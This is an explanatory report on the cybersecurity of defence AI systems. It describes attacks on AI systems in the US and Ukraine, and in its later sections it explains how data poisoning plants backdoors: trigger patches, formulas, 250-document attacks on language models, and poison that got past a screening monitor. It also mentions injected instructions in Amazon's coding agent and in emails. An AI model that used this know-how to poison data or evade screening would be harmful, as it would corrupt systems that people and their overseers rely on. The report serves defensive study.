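# Cybersecurity of defence AI systems: the threats, and the case for a consistent security footprint

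## What is a defence AI system, and what does securing one involve?

A defence AI system is a machine-learning model that armed forces use, together with its data, the software and hardware that run it, and its connections to other systems. The model might summarise documents for a logistics office, combine intelligence feeds for a headquarters, or pick out vehicles in drone video. Securing it means stopping an enemy from stealing its secrets, corrupting its output or shutting it down.

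Much of that work is ordinary computer security, because models run on ordinary computers with operating systems, passwords and network cables. Some of it is different, because an enemy can mislead a model without breaking into a computer, by planting bad examples in its training data or by painting a pattern on a truck that a drone's camera will film. Most public documents on the problem come from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

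### Three deployments

GenAI.mil is the web portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial language models, the kind behind chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

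Anthropic's Claude should have joined them, but Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, attributed its absence to a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use, and later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge found that label unlawful in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

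The portal has many users, though officials disagree on how many. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people there used any generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, attributes its higher figure to a top official. The two figures cannot both be current, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal. Mazol's is probably out of date, since MeriTalk attributed the same 1.7 million to the Pentagon's announcement of Grok three weeks earlier.

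Staff may put controlled unclassified information into the portal. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) defines this as sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards. The Department of War expects ChatGPT Mil to support planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff have also used the portal to build about 100,000 agents, models set up to carry out tasks with less supervision. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promises that data from the portal stays inside the government's environment and does not train the company's public or commercial models. Users have no way to check this.

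The Maven Smart System, by contrast, is command software that brings data feeds and intelligence reports together for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built it, and the Pentagon's AI office runs it. That office took the name Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to figures from Mazol in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

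Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley is responsible for the system, and his figure does not separate Maven's contribution from what the same forces would have managed without it. Even heavily discounted, the figure gives some idea of how little time anyone has to double-check a feed. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley has also said Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. Consolidation leaves fewer systems to protect, but a corrupted feed in the one that remains reaches everybody who relies on it. It also has limits, since the Army is fielding its own command system.

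A recognition model on a drone is much smaller. For each camera frame, the model outputs boxes around objects, a label for each box ("truck", "tank") and a score for how strongly the pixels match that label. Other software drops the boxes with low scores and passes the rest to a human operator or to the drone's own steering. The software runs on a small computer inside the drone, because a radio link to a data centre adds delay and an enemy can jam it. That makes the drone an edge device, meaning equipment that runs a model where the data is gathered, often with a poor network link or none. Updates may have to wait until the drone lands. If it comes down in enemy-held territory, the enemy can take the computer with the model still on it.

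The security concern therefore varies by deployment. GenAI.mil has well over a million legitimate users, any of whom might lose a password. The concern with Maven is the number of incoming feeds, and the concern with the drone is that a stranger can pick it up.

### The parts, and how an enemy attacks each

All three deployments have the same kinds of parts, and each part has its own characteristic weakness.

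| Part | Main attack |
|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning: an enemy alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. |
| Model | Evasion attack: an enemy changes the model's input so that a sound model gives a wrong answer. |
| Infrastructure layer (the computers, operating systems and networks that host the model) | Intrusion: an attacker exploits a software flaw and takes control of the host. |
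| Device | Capture: an enemy recovers the hardware and copies the model from it. |
| Users | Deception: an attacker tricks someone into giving up a login or opening a booby-trapped document. |
| Supplier | Tampering: someone plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, before delivery. |

The Pentagon's main guidance on the subject, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), divides an AI system more coarsely, into the model and the infrastructure layer. It describes the infrastructure layer as a kind of security wrapper around the model, which supplies computing power, monitors for intruders and helps the system recover after an incident. A model can rely on protections that its host already provides, known as inheritance, so its developers don't have to build every safeguard again.

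However, the protection an AI system inherits from its wrapper is limited. A good wrapper keeps intruders out of the computer, but an attacker can carry out an evasion attack without breaking in. The misleading picture arrives through the camera as valid input, so the host has no basis for rejecting it.

Attacks can also come at different stages of a system's life. In the DoD guide, the threats begin with purchasing, when a buyer may receive a poisoned dataset or compromised hardware. During development, they include unauthorised access and attempts to work out which records were in the training data. Once the system is in use, they also include reverse engineering and the manipulation of live data. Even a retired system is a risk, because its disks may still hold the training data, the test results and the weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make a model behave as it does,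 so anyone who copies them has copied the model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort their goals under these three words, and US law uses the same three.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Suppose a supply officer uses a chat tool to plan a brigade's fuel deliveries, and an intruder copies the conversation. The tool still works, but the enemy now knows roughly where the brigade is going and when. A model's weights need the same protection, because an enemy with a copy of a drone's recognition model can test camouflage against it in a workshop until something works.

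Integrity means that nobody has altered the system's information or behaviour without permission. If an intruder shifts the coordinates in one of a command system's feeds by a kilometre, an artillery strike could hit an empty field or friendly troops. Such changes can be hard to notice because the map on the screen still looks normal.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. An enemy might jam the link between a headquarters and its data centre an hour before attacking. DoD also warns that an attacker could wear down the defenders by sending queries designed to make monitoring use more resources. Availability can also fail without an enemy. Stanley has said that the shortage of computing capacity scares him, and personnel who had come to depend on Claude lost it when the Pentagon ordered them to purge Anthropic's products from national security systems.

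According to DoD, confidentiality and integrity are often the main security goals for an AI system, and availability matters because troops need information in time to use it. The right balance depends on the mission, and the goals sometimes conflict. For example, engineers could encrypt a drone's model so that it unlocks only after contact with headquarters. An enemy who captured the drone would then learn very little from it, but the drone would be useless to its owners if jamming blocked that contact.

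### Why a model differs from ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. A model's behaviour comes from training instead, and a little notation helps to show what that changes. Treat the model as a function *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, such as the pixels of one video frame, and *w* is the weights, which can run to millions or billions of numbers. The developers collect examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on, each pairing an input with its correct answer. A training program then adjusts *w* in small steps to reduce the total error over all the examples:

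Σ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ*, *w*), *yᵢ* )

Here *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. No one ever writes a rule for what a tank looks like.

Several of the attacks in the table correspond to symbols in this expression. Data poisoning changes the pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), so training produces weights that fit the altered examples. In model theft, the attacker steals the weights, *w*. An evasion attack changes *x* after training and leaves the weights alone.

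The faults of such a system are not visible in its code. If a conventional program lets in users without a password, an engineer can find where the code is missing a check. The code that runs a recognition model is short and may be flawless even if the model mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher. That mistake comes from the combined effect of a great many weights that also contribute to its correct answers. Standard vulnerability scanners help little because they look for catalogued flaws in software. A clean scan is some evidence that the host is secure, but it reveals little about what the model has learned. Engineers have to find the model's faults mostly by testing it on inputs, and they cannot test every possible input.

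Models are also harder to repair. The same weights serve every input, so retraining a model to fix one fault can change its answers elsewhere, and the team has to repeat its tests. Fixing a flaw in the infrastructure layer can also disturb the model, so DoD wants engineers to retest it after administrators make such a fix. Retraining also needs computing power, and Mazol has said that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

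A team can address some faults without retraining the model, by filtering suspicious inputs, restricting what the model's output can trigger, or reverting to an earlier version. Reverting only helps if the earlier version is sound, and a poisoned dataset may have contaminated both versions.

Models can also get worse without an attack. When the other side buys new vehicles or the season changes, the scenes in front of the camera stop resembling the training examples, which is called drift. DoD therefore tells organisations to decide before deployment what will trigger retraining. They must also decide when a model stops learning. A model that keeps learning in the field can adapt to new conditions, but it also gives an enemy a constant opportunity to feed it bad examples.

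### Permission to operate

Every Pentagon system needs an authorisation to operate, the formal permission to run on military networks. A senior authorising official grants it after weighing security test evidence and deciding whether the mission justifies the remaining risk. Under the DoD guide, this authorisation belongs to the infrastructure layer, and the model gets none of its own. The model's developers assess it separately, and the results go into the host system's file, including where the model came from, how it was trained and what the tests found. Adding a model to an authorised system does not usually require a new decision, though the authorising official can insist on one. DoD concedes that it has no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

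Data impact levels set how sensitive the information in a given cloud service may be. Level 2 covers public information. Level 4 allows controlled unclassified information if the cloud company adds Pentagon-specific protections to those the US government generally requires of its cloud suppliers. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, as Vincent explained, and all three models on GenAI.mil have cleared it. Secret and top-secret work takes place on separate networks, where Mazol intends to make the same kind of commercial models available.

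When the portal opened, the Department of War told staff that these certifications made its tools "secure for operational use". That is an overstatement, because an impact level is a judgement about where the data is held. The department says Gemini draws on retrieved documents and Google Search, and an impact level does not measure whether a sentence planted in a document could steer Gemini's answer.

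### A consistent security footprint

DoD lets each of its organisations set its own tolerance for risk, so two services (branches of the armed forces, such as the Army and the Navy) could run the same model with quite different protections. A "security footprint" is the whole set of protections actually in force on a system or group of systems. Official documents usually call it the "security posture". A security footprint is consistent when every system that shares data or trust meets the same minimum protections, wherever it runs and whoever owns it. For example, if a drone sends reports to a command system in a data centre, both must meet the same minimum, though their protections need not be identical.

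## Who attacks defence AI systems, and which attacks are on record?

State intelligence services, military units, criminals and insiders have reasons to attack a defence AI system. The attacks on public record are mostly ordinary break-ins at the networks and suppliers around such systems. Most recorded attacks on the models themselves took place at civilian companies or in laboratories, although secrecy makes the military record hard to assess.

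### Attackers and their aims

Intelligence services usually want to stay unnoticed. Secretly copying a headquarters' chat queries or a drone model's weights is more useful to them than causing a crash that alerts the owner. They are also patient enough to go through suppliers. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a 2025 finding by American intelligence agencies that foreign states were targeting defence contractors for sensitive information. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), linked states to about 75% of the more than 200 infrastructure incidents the centre handled in the year to May 2026. The share for military networks may differ.

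Military cyber and electronic warfare units time their attacks to the battle. Besides jamming radio links, they might broadcast false satellite-navigation signals so that a drone misjudges its position. An intruder in a command system could keep a moving column from appearing on its map for an afternoon. Esti Peshin, a former cyber executive at Israel Aerospace Industries, argued in The Jerusalem Post that a manipulated model or sensor feed can blind a force as effectively as physical sabotage, but cited no military incident.

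Criminals want money. They can encrypt a contractor's files and demand a ransom, sell a stolen login to a foreign government, or hijack AI servers for their computing power. A target-recognition model is of little use to them unless they can sell it.

Insiders already have access to the systems they might attack. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His case did not involve AI, but someone with similar access to a model could carry its weights out on a drive or secretly relabel its training images.

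### Break-ins at military networks and suppliers

The best-documented military case is the breach of one US state's Army National Guard network. Hackers "extensively compromised" the network between March and December 2024, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that Defense One (2025) described. The memo summarises Pentagon findings and attributes the breach to Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials tie to the Chinese government. China's embassy in Washington replied that the United States had failed to prove Chinese involvement, according to Security Magazine's *Salt Typhoon Hacks National Guard Systems* (2025).

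The hackers copied the network's configuration and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories. The stolen data included administrator credentials and network diagrams. MeriTalk reported that Homeland Security analysts thought it could help Beijing hack other states' Guard units, and possibly the state agencies that help defend power and water systems. No AI model was involved, as far as public accounts show. The danger to AI is indirect, because an administrator's password can also open a server that holds a model's weights.

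A case from December 2026 is closer to AI but less certain. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a "reported" data breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud-computing platform. An attacker who controls such a platform can reach anything that runs on it.

Suppliers give attackers many more possible entry points. The Pentagon relies on roughly 200,000 companies, about three-quarters of them small businesses, and many keep sensitive military information on their own computers. According to GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections. The finding is old, but the certification scheme the Pentagon created in response only began to appear in contracts in November 2025 and will take three years to phase in.

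### Drone software in the war in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine fly large numbers of modified consumer drones, and hackers have attacked the software used to modify them. Russian developers distribute "1001", replacement firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) for the Chinese-made DJI Mavic 3. According to an analysis from Tufts University, it removes the manufacturer's restrictions and switches off the identification signal that drone detectors pick up. It was on almost 200,000 Russian drones by March 2025, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*.

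In July 2025 the developers announced that unidentified hackers had breached the servers that deliver the 1001 firmware. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the intruders put false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system. The developers' own report is fairly good evidence that the breach happened. Their claims that the firmware was intact and that the risk of hidden code was "extremely low" deserve less trust, because they needed to keep their users and still told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution.

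Although the 1001 firmware is not an AI model, a drone's recognition model also needs updates, and an attacker who controlled the update server could send a doctored model to a whole fleet at once. In February 2024, a volunteer group called the IT Army of Ukraine claimed an earlier attack, which only slowed Russian drone updates for a while. The journalist David Hambling thought the same method could have planted malware on the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time*.

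Other cases rest on the attackers' word:

- Ukrainian military intelligence said its hackers had knocked out servers behind Russia's modified drone software and that Russian troops lost access to their drones, according to the Kyiv Post.
- The same agency, working with two hacker groups, claimed in July 2025 to have stolen 47 terabytes of technical data, along with source code, from the Russian drone maker Gaskar and to have crippled 250 of its systems. BeyondMachines (2025) lists the claimed haul. Gaskar denied that the attack succeeded, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian hackers say they compromised a major Russian drone company* notes.
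- Hackers said they had spent more than six months inside the systems of Russian drone operators, until February 2026, and that Ukrainian forces struck command posts and launch sites as a result. Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* relays the account. President Zelenskyy had separately confirmed one related detail, that Russia coordinated drone attacks from Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media, but that does not confirm the hack.

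Ukraine has also put malware on its own drones to hurt whoever captures and reuses them, according to a Forbes report that Euromaidan Press (2025) summarised. The malware can disable the drone or reveal the new operator's position. An army therefore takes a risk when it plugs in a captured drone to study its AI model.

Russia appears to be trying similar things. Officials told Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council that Russian hackers target drone makers and their suppliers to steal documents and substitute software and firmware. This is Ukraine's account of Russia's aims, which is weaker evidence than a drone with altered software or firmware would be.

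### Attacks on civilian AI systems

Attackers have had more success against civilian AI, and the companies involved have confirmed some of the attacks. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of those users, who needed only the ability to talk to it.

In July 2025 someone broke into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant, and inserted instructions telling its AI agent to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the altered version to customers. It later confirmed the tampering in a security bulletin, without naming a culprit, and said a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

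The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that unidentified attackers had spent months breaking into servers that ran Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many computers. Ray accepted commands without a password because its developers assumed users would keep it on a private network, but many had left it open to the internet. The attackers took credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, though the same access would have let them alter the models.

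Researchers have demonstrated other attacks in laboratories, such as poisoning training data and fooling object detectors with printed patterns. These experiments show that an attack can work under test conditions. None of the military cases above involved either technique.

### How AI has changed the tempo

During 2026, attackers began to hand much of their work to AI agents. The most prominent tool for this is ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, with little effect. A survey of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the 8,427 pages belong to researchers rather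 than attackers.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes how such an attack works. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) The agent maps the target's websites and login pages and tries common passwords across many accounts. When a request fails, it changes the request and tries again, and it immediately uses any password it finds. It then exploits a chain of minor configuration mistakes until it has administrator control. Attackers also hijack the accounts that programs use to communicate with each other, because that traffic looks normal.

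The FBI dates these campaigns to at least October 2026 and says their targets include government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies and elsewhere. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

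On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said began in September. In its statement, quoted at length by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the centre said the tools are fast, thorough and cheap to run. But it found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit, and it thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the centre warned that later ones may be stealthier.

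Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if the agents mostly rely on weak passwords and old configuration mistakes, as the FBI describes.

That may not last. On 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This announcement was about what the best models can do, whereas the November statement was about tools that ordinary attackers already have. Defence AI systems have to stay secure when ordinary attackers get the capabilities that only the best models have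 now.

For armed forces, the fall in cost probably matters most at their suppliers, because an attacker with cheap AI agents can probe all of the Pentagon's 200,000 contractors. Ten people who each probed one company a day would need about 55 years to do the same. They would have to pick their targets, and might overlook a small firm that made one part for a drone's computer.

Defenders are automating too. The FBI recommends automatically revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read its network sensors and act against intruders. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports an Army official's worry that vulnerable agents would leave the service more exposed than before, because an enemy could attack the agents.

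### Old equipment as a way in

An attacker's easiest route to a new AI model may be through old, poorly maintained networks. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, has said decades of delayed maintenance have left them in "potential peril", according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

The problem extends to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and generators. These systems control the power and water supply on military bases (Walsh, 2019, *How to best protect military industrial control systems from cyberattacks*). A data centre needs electricity and cooling, so an intruder who shut down the chillers could take a model offline without breaking into its servers.

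Connecting old weapons to a command system creates a different problem. If a ship's radar runs on a computer too old for current security software, an intruder on that computer could send false tracks to the command system, which would accept them because they came from a friendly ship. None of the cases above followed this route, but Pentagon leaders take it seriously enough to be working on securing legacy hardware, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026).

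Organisations usually fix the most severe flaws first, which can miss such routes. The FBI advises them to start with whatever lies on a path to their critical systems. By that standard, a minor flaw in a chiller's controller may be more urgent than a serious one in an isolated office computer.

### Is ordinary intrusion the bigger threat?

The record so far suggests that stolen passwords and unpatched software are a greater threat to defence AI than attacks on the model. Every confirmed military case above was an ordinary intrusion. Intrusion also gives attackers more options, since someone with an administrator's password can copy the weights, corrupt the training data or switch the system off. Many attacks on a model begin with an intrusion, so better passwords and faster patching would stop some of them too.

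But the number of known cases is a poor measure of danger. Intrusions leave traces in logs, while a successful evasion attack leaves only a wrong answer, which looks like any other model mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a force suffers 20 intrusions and 20 evasion attacks, and that its investigators recognise half of the intrusions but only one in 50 of the evasion attacks. Its records would probably show ten intrusions and no evasion attacks.

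The claim is probably right for GenAI.mil and Maven, which sit on large networks with many users. Even there, perfect passwords would not remove the risk. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions for an AI tool in an ordinary email or invoice. The claim is much weaker for a drone, which may have no network connection to break into during flight but whose camera is still vulnerable to evasion attacks.

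### What secrecy hides

Reuters' *US National Guard unit was 'extensively' hacked by Salt Typhoon in 2024* reports that the National Guard case became public only because Property of the People, a transparency group, obtained the memo. Even then, the name of the state stayed secret. The FBI's December warning lists 102 internet addresses tied to the attackers but no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It also gives no count of incidents, and an outsider cannot tell from it whether any target was military or ran an AI model.

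The attacks that become public are also a biased sample. Ukraine has announced many of its operations, which helps morale and embarrasses Russia, while the companies it names have good reason to deny them. Intelligence services seldom announce a theft that is still useful to them. An air force that discovered a painted pattern had hidden missile launchers from its drones would want to keep this quiet, because publishing the case would let others copy the technique.

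## How can training data, suppliers and downloaded models be used to corrupt a system?

An attacker who cannot break into a military network can tamper with data, software or hardware that its owner will approve and bring inside. Armed forces rarely build an AI system from scratch. They download public images, start from models trained by others, install free software libraries and buy chips through long supply chains. An attacker can corrupt any of these before it reaches the network.

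### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A crude attacker mislabels training examples at random. This makes the model worse overall, so its owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model performs well until the trigger appears.

Suppose an attacker wants a drone's recognition model to mistake any tank with a certain yellow square on it for a civilian car. The attacker copies some of the tank pictures in the training data, pastes the square onto each copy and changes the label to "car". The training program now adjusts the weights, *w*, to reduce

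Σ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ*, *w*), *yᵢ* ) + Σ *L*( *f*(*xⱼ* + *t*, *w*), *y′* )

The left-hand sum covers the clean examples, and the right-hand sum covers the poisoned ones, where *t* is the square and *y′* is the false label. Both sums are small if the model learns to recognise tanks as usual and to treat the square as overwhelming evidence of a car. Because no clean picture contains the square, learning to respond to it barely reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

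Engineers usually test a model on pictures they held back from training. If none of those pictures contains the square, the test won't activate the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the collection before the engineers set the test pictures aside, some test pictures contain the square, but they also carry the false label, so the test counts the model's wrong answer as right. Testers can't try every possible trigger, since a square of 25 by 25 black or white pixels has 2⁶²⁵ patterns. Some researchers search for likely triggers by working backwards from the weights, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

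### A trial on military vehicles

TNO, a Dutch research institute, ran one of the few public tests of poisoning on military images. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,456 pictures from public sources, containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small, colourful patch into some of the training pictures and changed the labels to "military truck". They then retrained two versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and counted how often a patch in a test picture produced the answer "truck". They tried nine patch sizes, and the table gives the best result for each setting.

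| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success, YOLOv3 | Attack success, YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | not tested | 10.0% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 52.2% | 49.5% |

This was a poor backdoor. In the most successful attack, the detector's score on clean pictures fell from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, a drop any competent tester would notice. The poisoned models also labelled vehicles without the patch as trucks about as often as vehicles with it, and sometimes more often. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the false labels, rather than the patch, probably caused most of the damage. The same attack had worked better on everyday photographs, where its inventors reached 75.7% on one standard dataset with 30% of the pictures poisoned.

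The TNO team also built AutoDetect, a detector for poisoned pictures. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well and artificial patches badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every 25-by-25-pixel slice of a picture and flags the picture if the highest error is unusually high compared with slices from pictures known to be clean. For the military set, the team needed only 99 clean pictures.

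Given one poisoned and one clean military picture, AutoDetect would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On two sets of everyday photographs, it scored about 97%. PAD, an existing patch finder, scored 90% on the military pictures but only 63% and 73% on the everyday photographs. Three methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than guessing on the one set they were tested on.

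AutoDetect did no better than chance on small patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and tuning it to that size raised the score only to 63%. The team's own best result with 30% of the pictures poisoned, the 39.4% in the table, came from a 10-pixel patch, although the team doubted that such small patches could poison a model effectively.

False alarms would also be a burden, because a real collection would contain a far smaller share of poisoned pictures than the half used in these trials. Suppose the detector judges 95% of both clean and poisoned pictures correctly, and an attacker has poisoned 100 pictures out of 100,000. The detector would catch 95 poisoned pictures but also flag 4,995 clean ones.

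Many published attacks assume that the attacker can add faint noise to an image just before the model receives it. Liezenga and colleagues consider this unlikely for military systems because strict cybersecurity protects the data and the cameras, so they studied patches that an enemy could print and stick on a tank. Their reasoning is sensible for a drone in flight, where the attacker would have to get between the camera and the computer. But they only assume that it holds for military systems in general, and one reason to doubt it is that hackers spent nine months inside a National Guard network. The team pasted its patches in digitally, so the trial does not show that a printed one would work.

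### How many poisoned examples are enough?

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). A large dataset may therefore not be safe, even though nobody could corrupt 40% of the public web.

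Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each made of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of gibberish. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

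The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

The Dutch and British-American results are not so far apart in absolute numbers. Forty per cent of TNO's whole collection is 582 pictures, and 40 per cent of the training portion is fewer. Nobody has shown that a few hundred poisoned pictures would also be enough in a collection of a million, but TNO's high percentages are only weak evidence that they would not.

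Getting 250 documents onto the web is easy, and commercial models like those on GenAI.mil are trained on web text. However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that companies do before releasing a model. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also easy, and gibberish mainly threatens availability. A backdoor that made a model quietly omit one unit from a summary would be more useful to an enemy, but might need more examples.

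### Poison that passes inspection

Two results from late 2026 show how inspecting data before training, the obvious defence, can fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model was set to write training data that would make a small model misbehave. After enough attempts, Claude produced data that got past a screening monitor, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

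*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In one experiment, the team trained a small network to read handwritten digits and included 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". After training, the network read nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but made that mistake with only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which the team had not poisoned. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made the mistake when the patch was absent.

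Every poisoned picture shows a low digit with a patch and is labelled "7", so training on these pictures alone could link the label to either low digits or the patch. The training data also contains correctly labelled pictures of low digits without the patch, so training links "7" to the patch.

The same thing happened with a language model. The team told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 lists written normally for other users to the training data, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. None of the lists contained a German word, so a person reading them would have found nothing wrong.

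A simple formula captures the pattern. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is roughly

*L* = 1 / ( 1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*) )

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015 and *L* rises to about 76%.

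An army might check a supplier's pictures by training a trial model on them alone. The trial could look fine, and the backdoor could appear only after engineers mix in the army's own clean pictures of the same vehicles. This is still an extrapolation. The experiments used small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, and unrelated clean data had little or no effect. The result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that later training on clean text weakens a backdoor, because in these experiments the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training run.

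Spot checks help against attacks that corrupt a large share of the data. If 20% of the labels are false, a reviewer who checks 50 random pictures is almost certain to find one. If an attacker has altered 250 pictures out of 100,000, the same check has about a 12% chance of finding one.

Provenance records list who collected and labelled each file, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. They expose later tampering and let engineers remove everything from a bad source before retraining. But a file poisoned before its fingerprint was taken will still match. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing features that mark where data came from, such as a supplier's template, because these could act as triggers.

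Congress has told the Pentagon to draw up a framework for risks such as tampered training data, according to *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025). The framework should require tests on the final data mixture as well as on each delivery.

### Files, libraries and chips

Loading a downloaded model can compromise a computer before anyone uses the model. Many models come in Python's "pickle" format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can include any command, so opening the file can run an attacker's program. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. One gave its maker remote control of any machine that loaded it.

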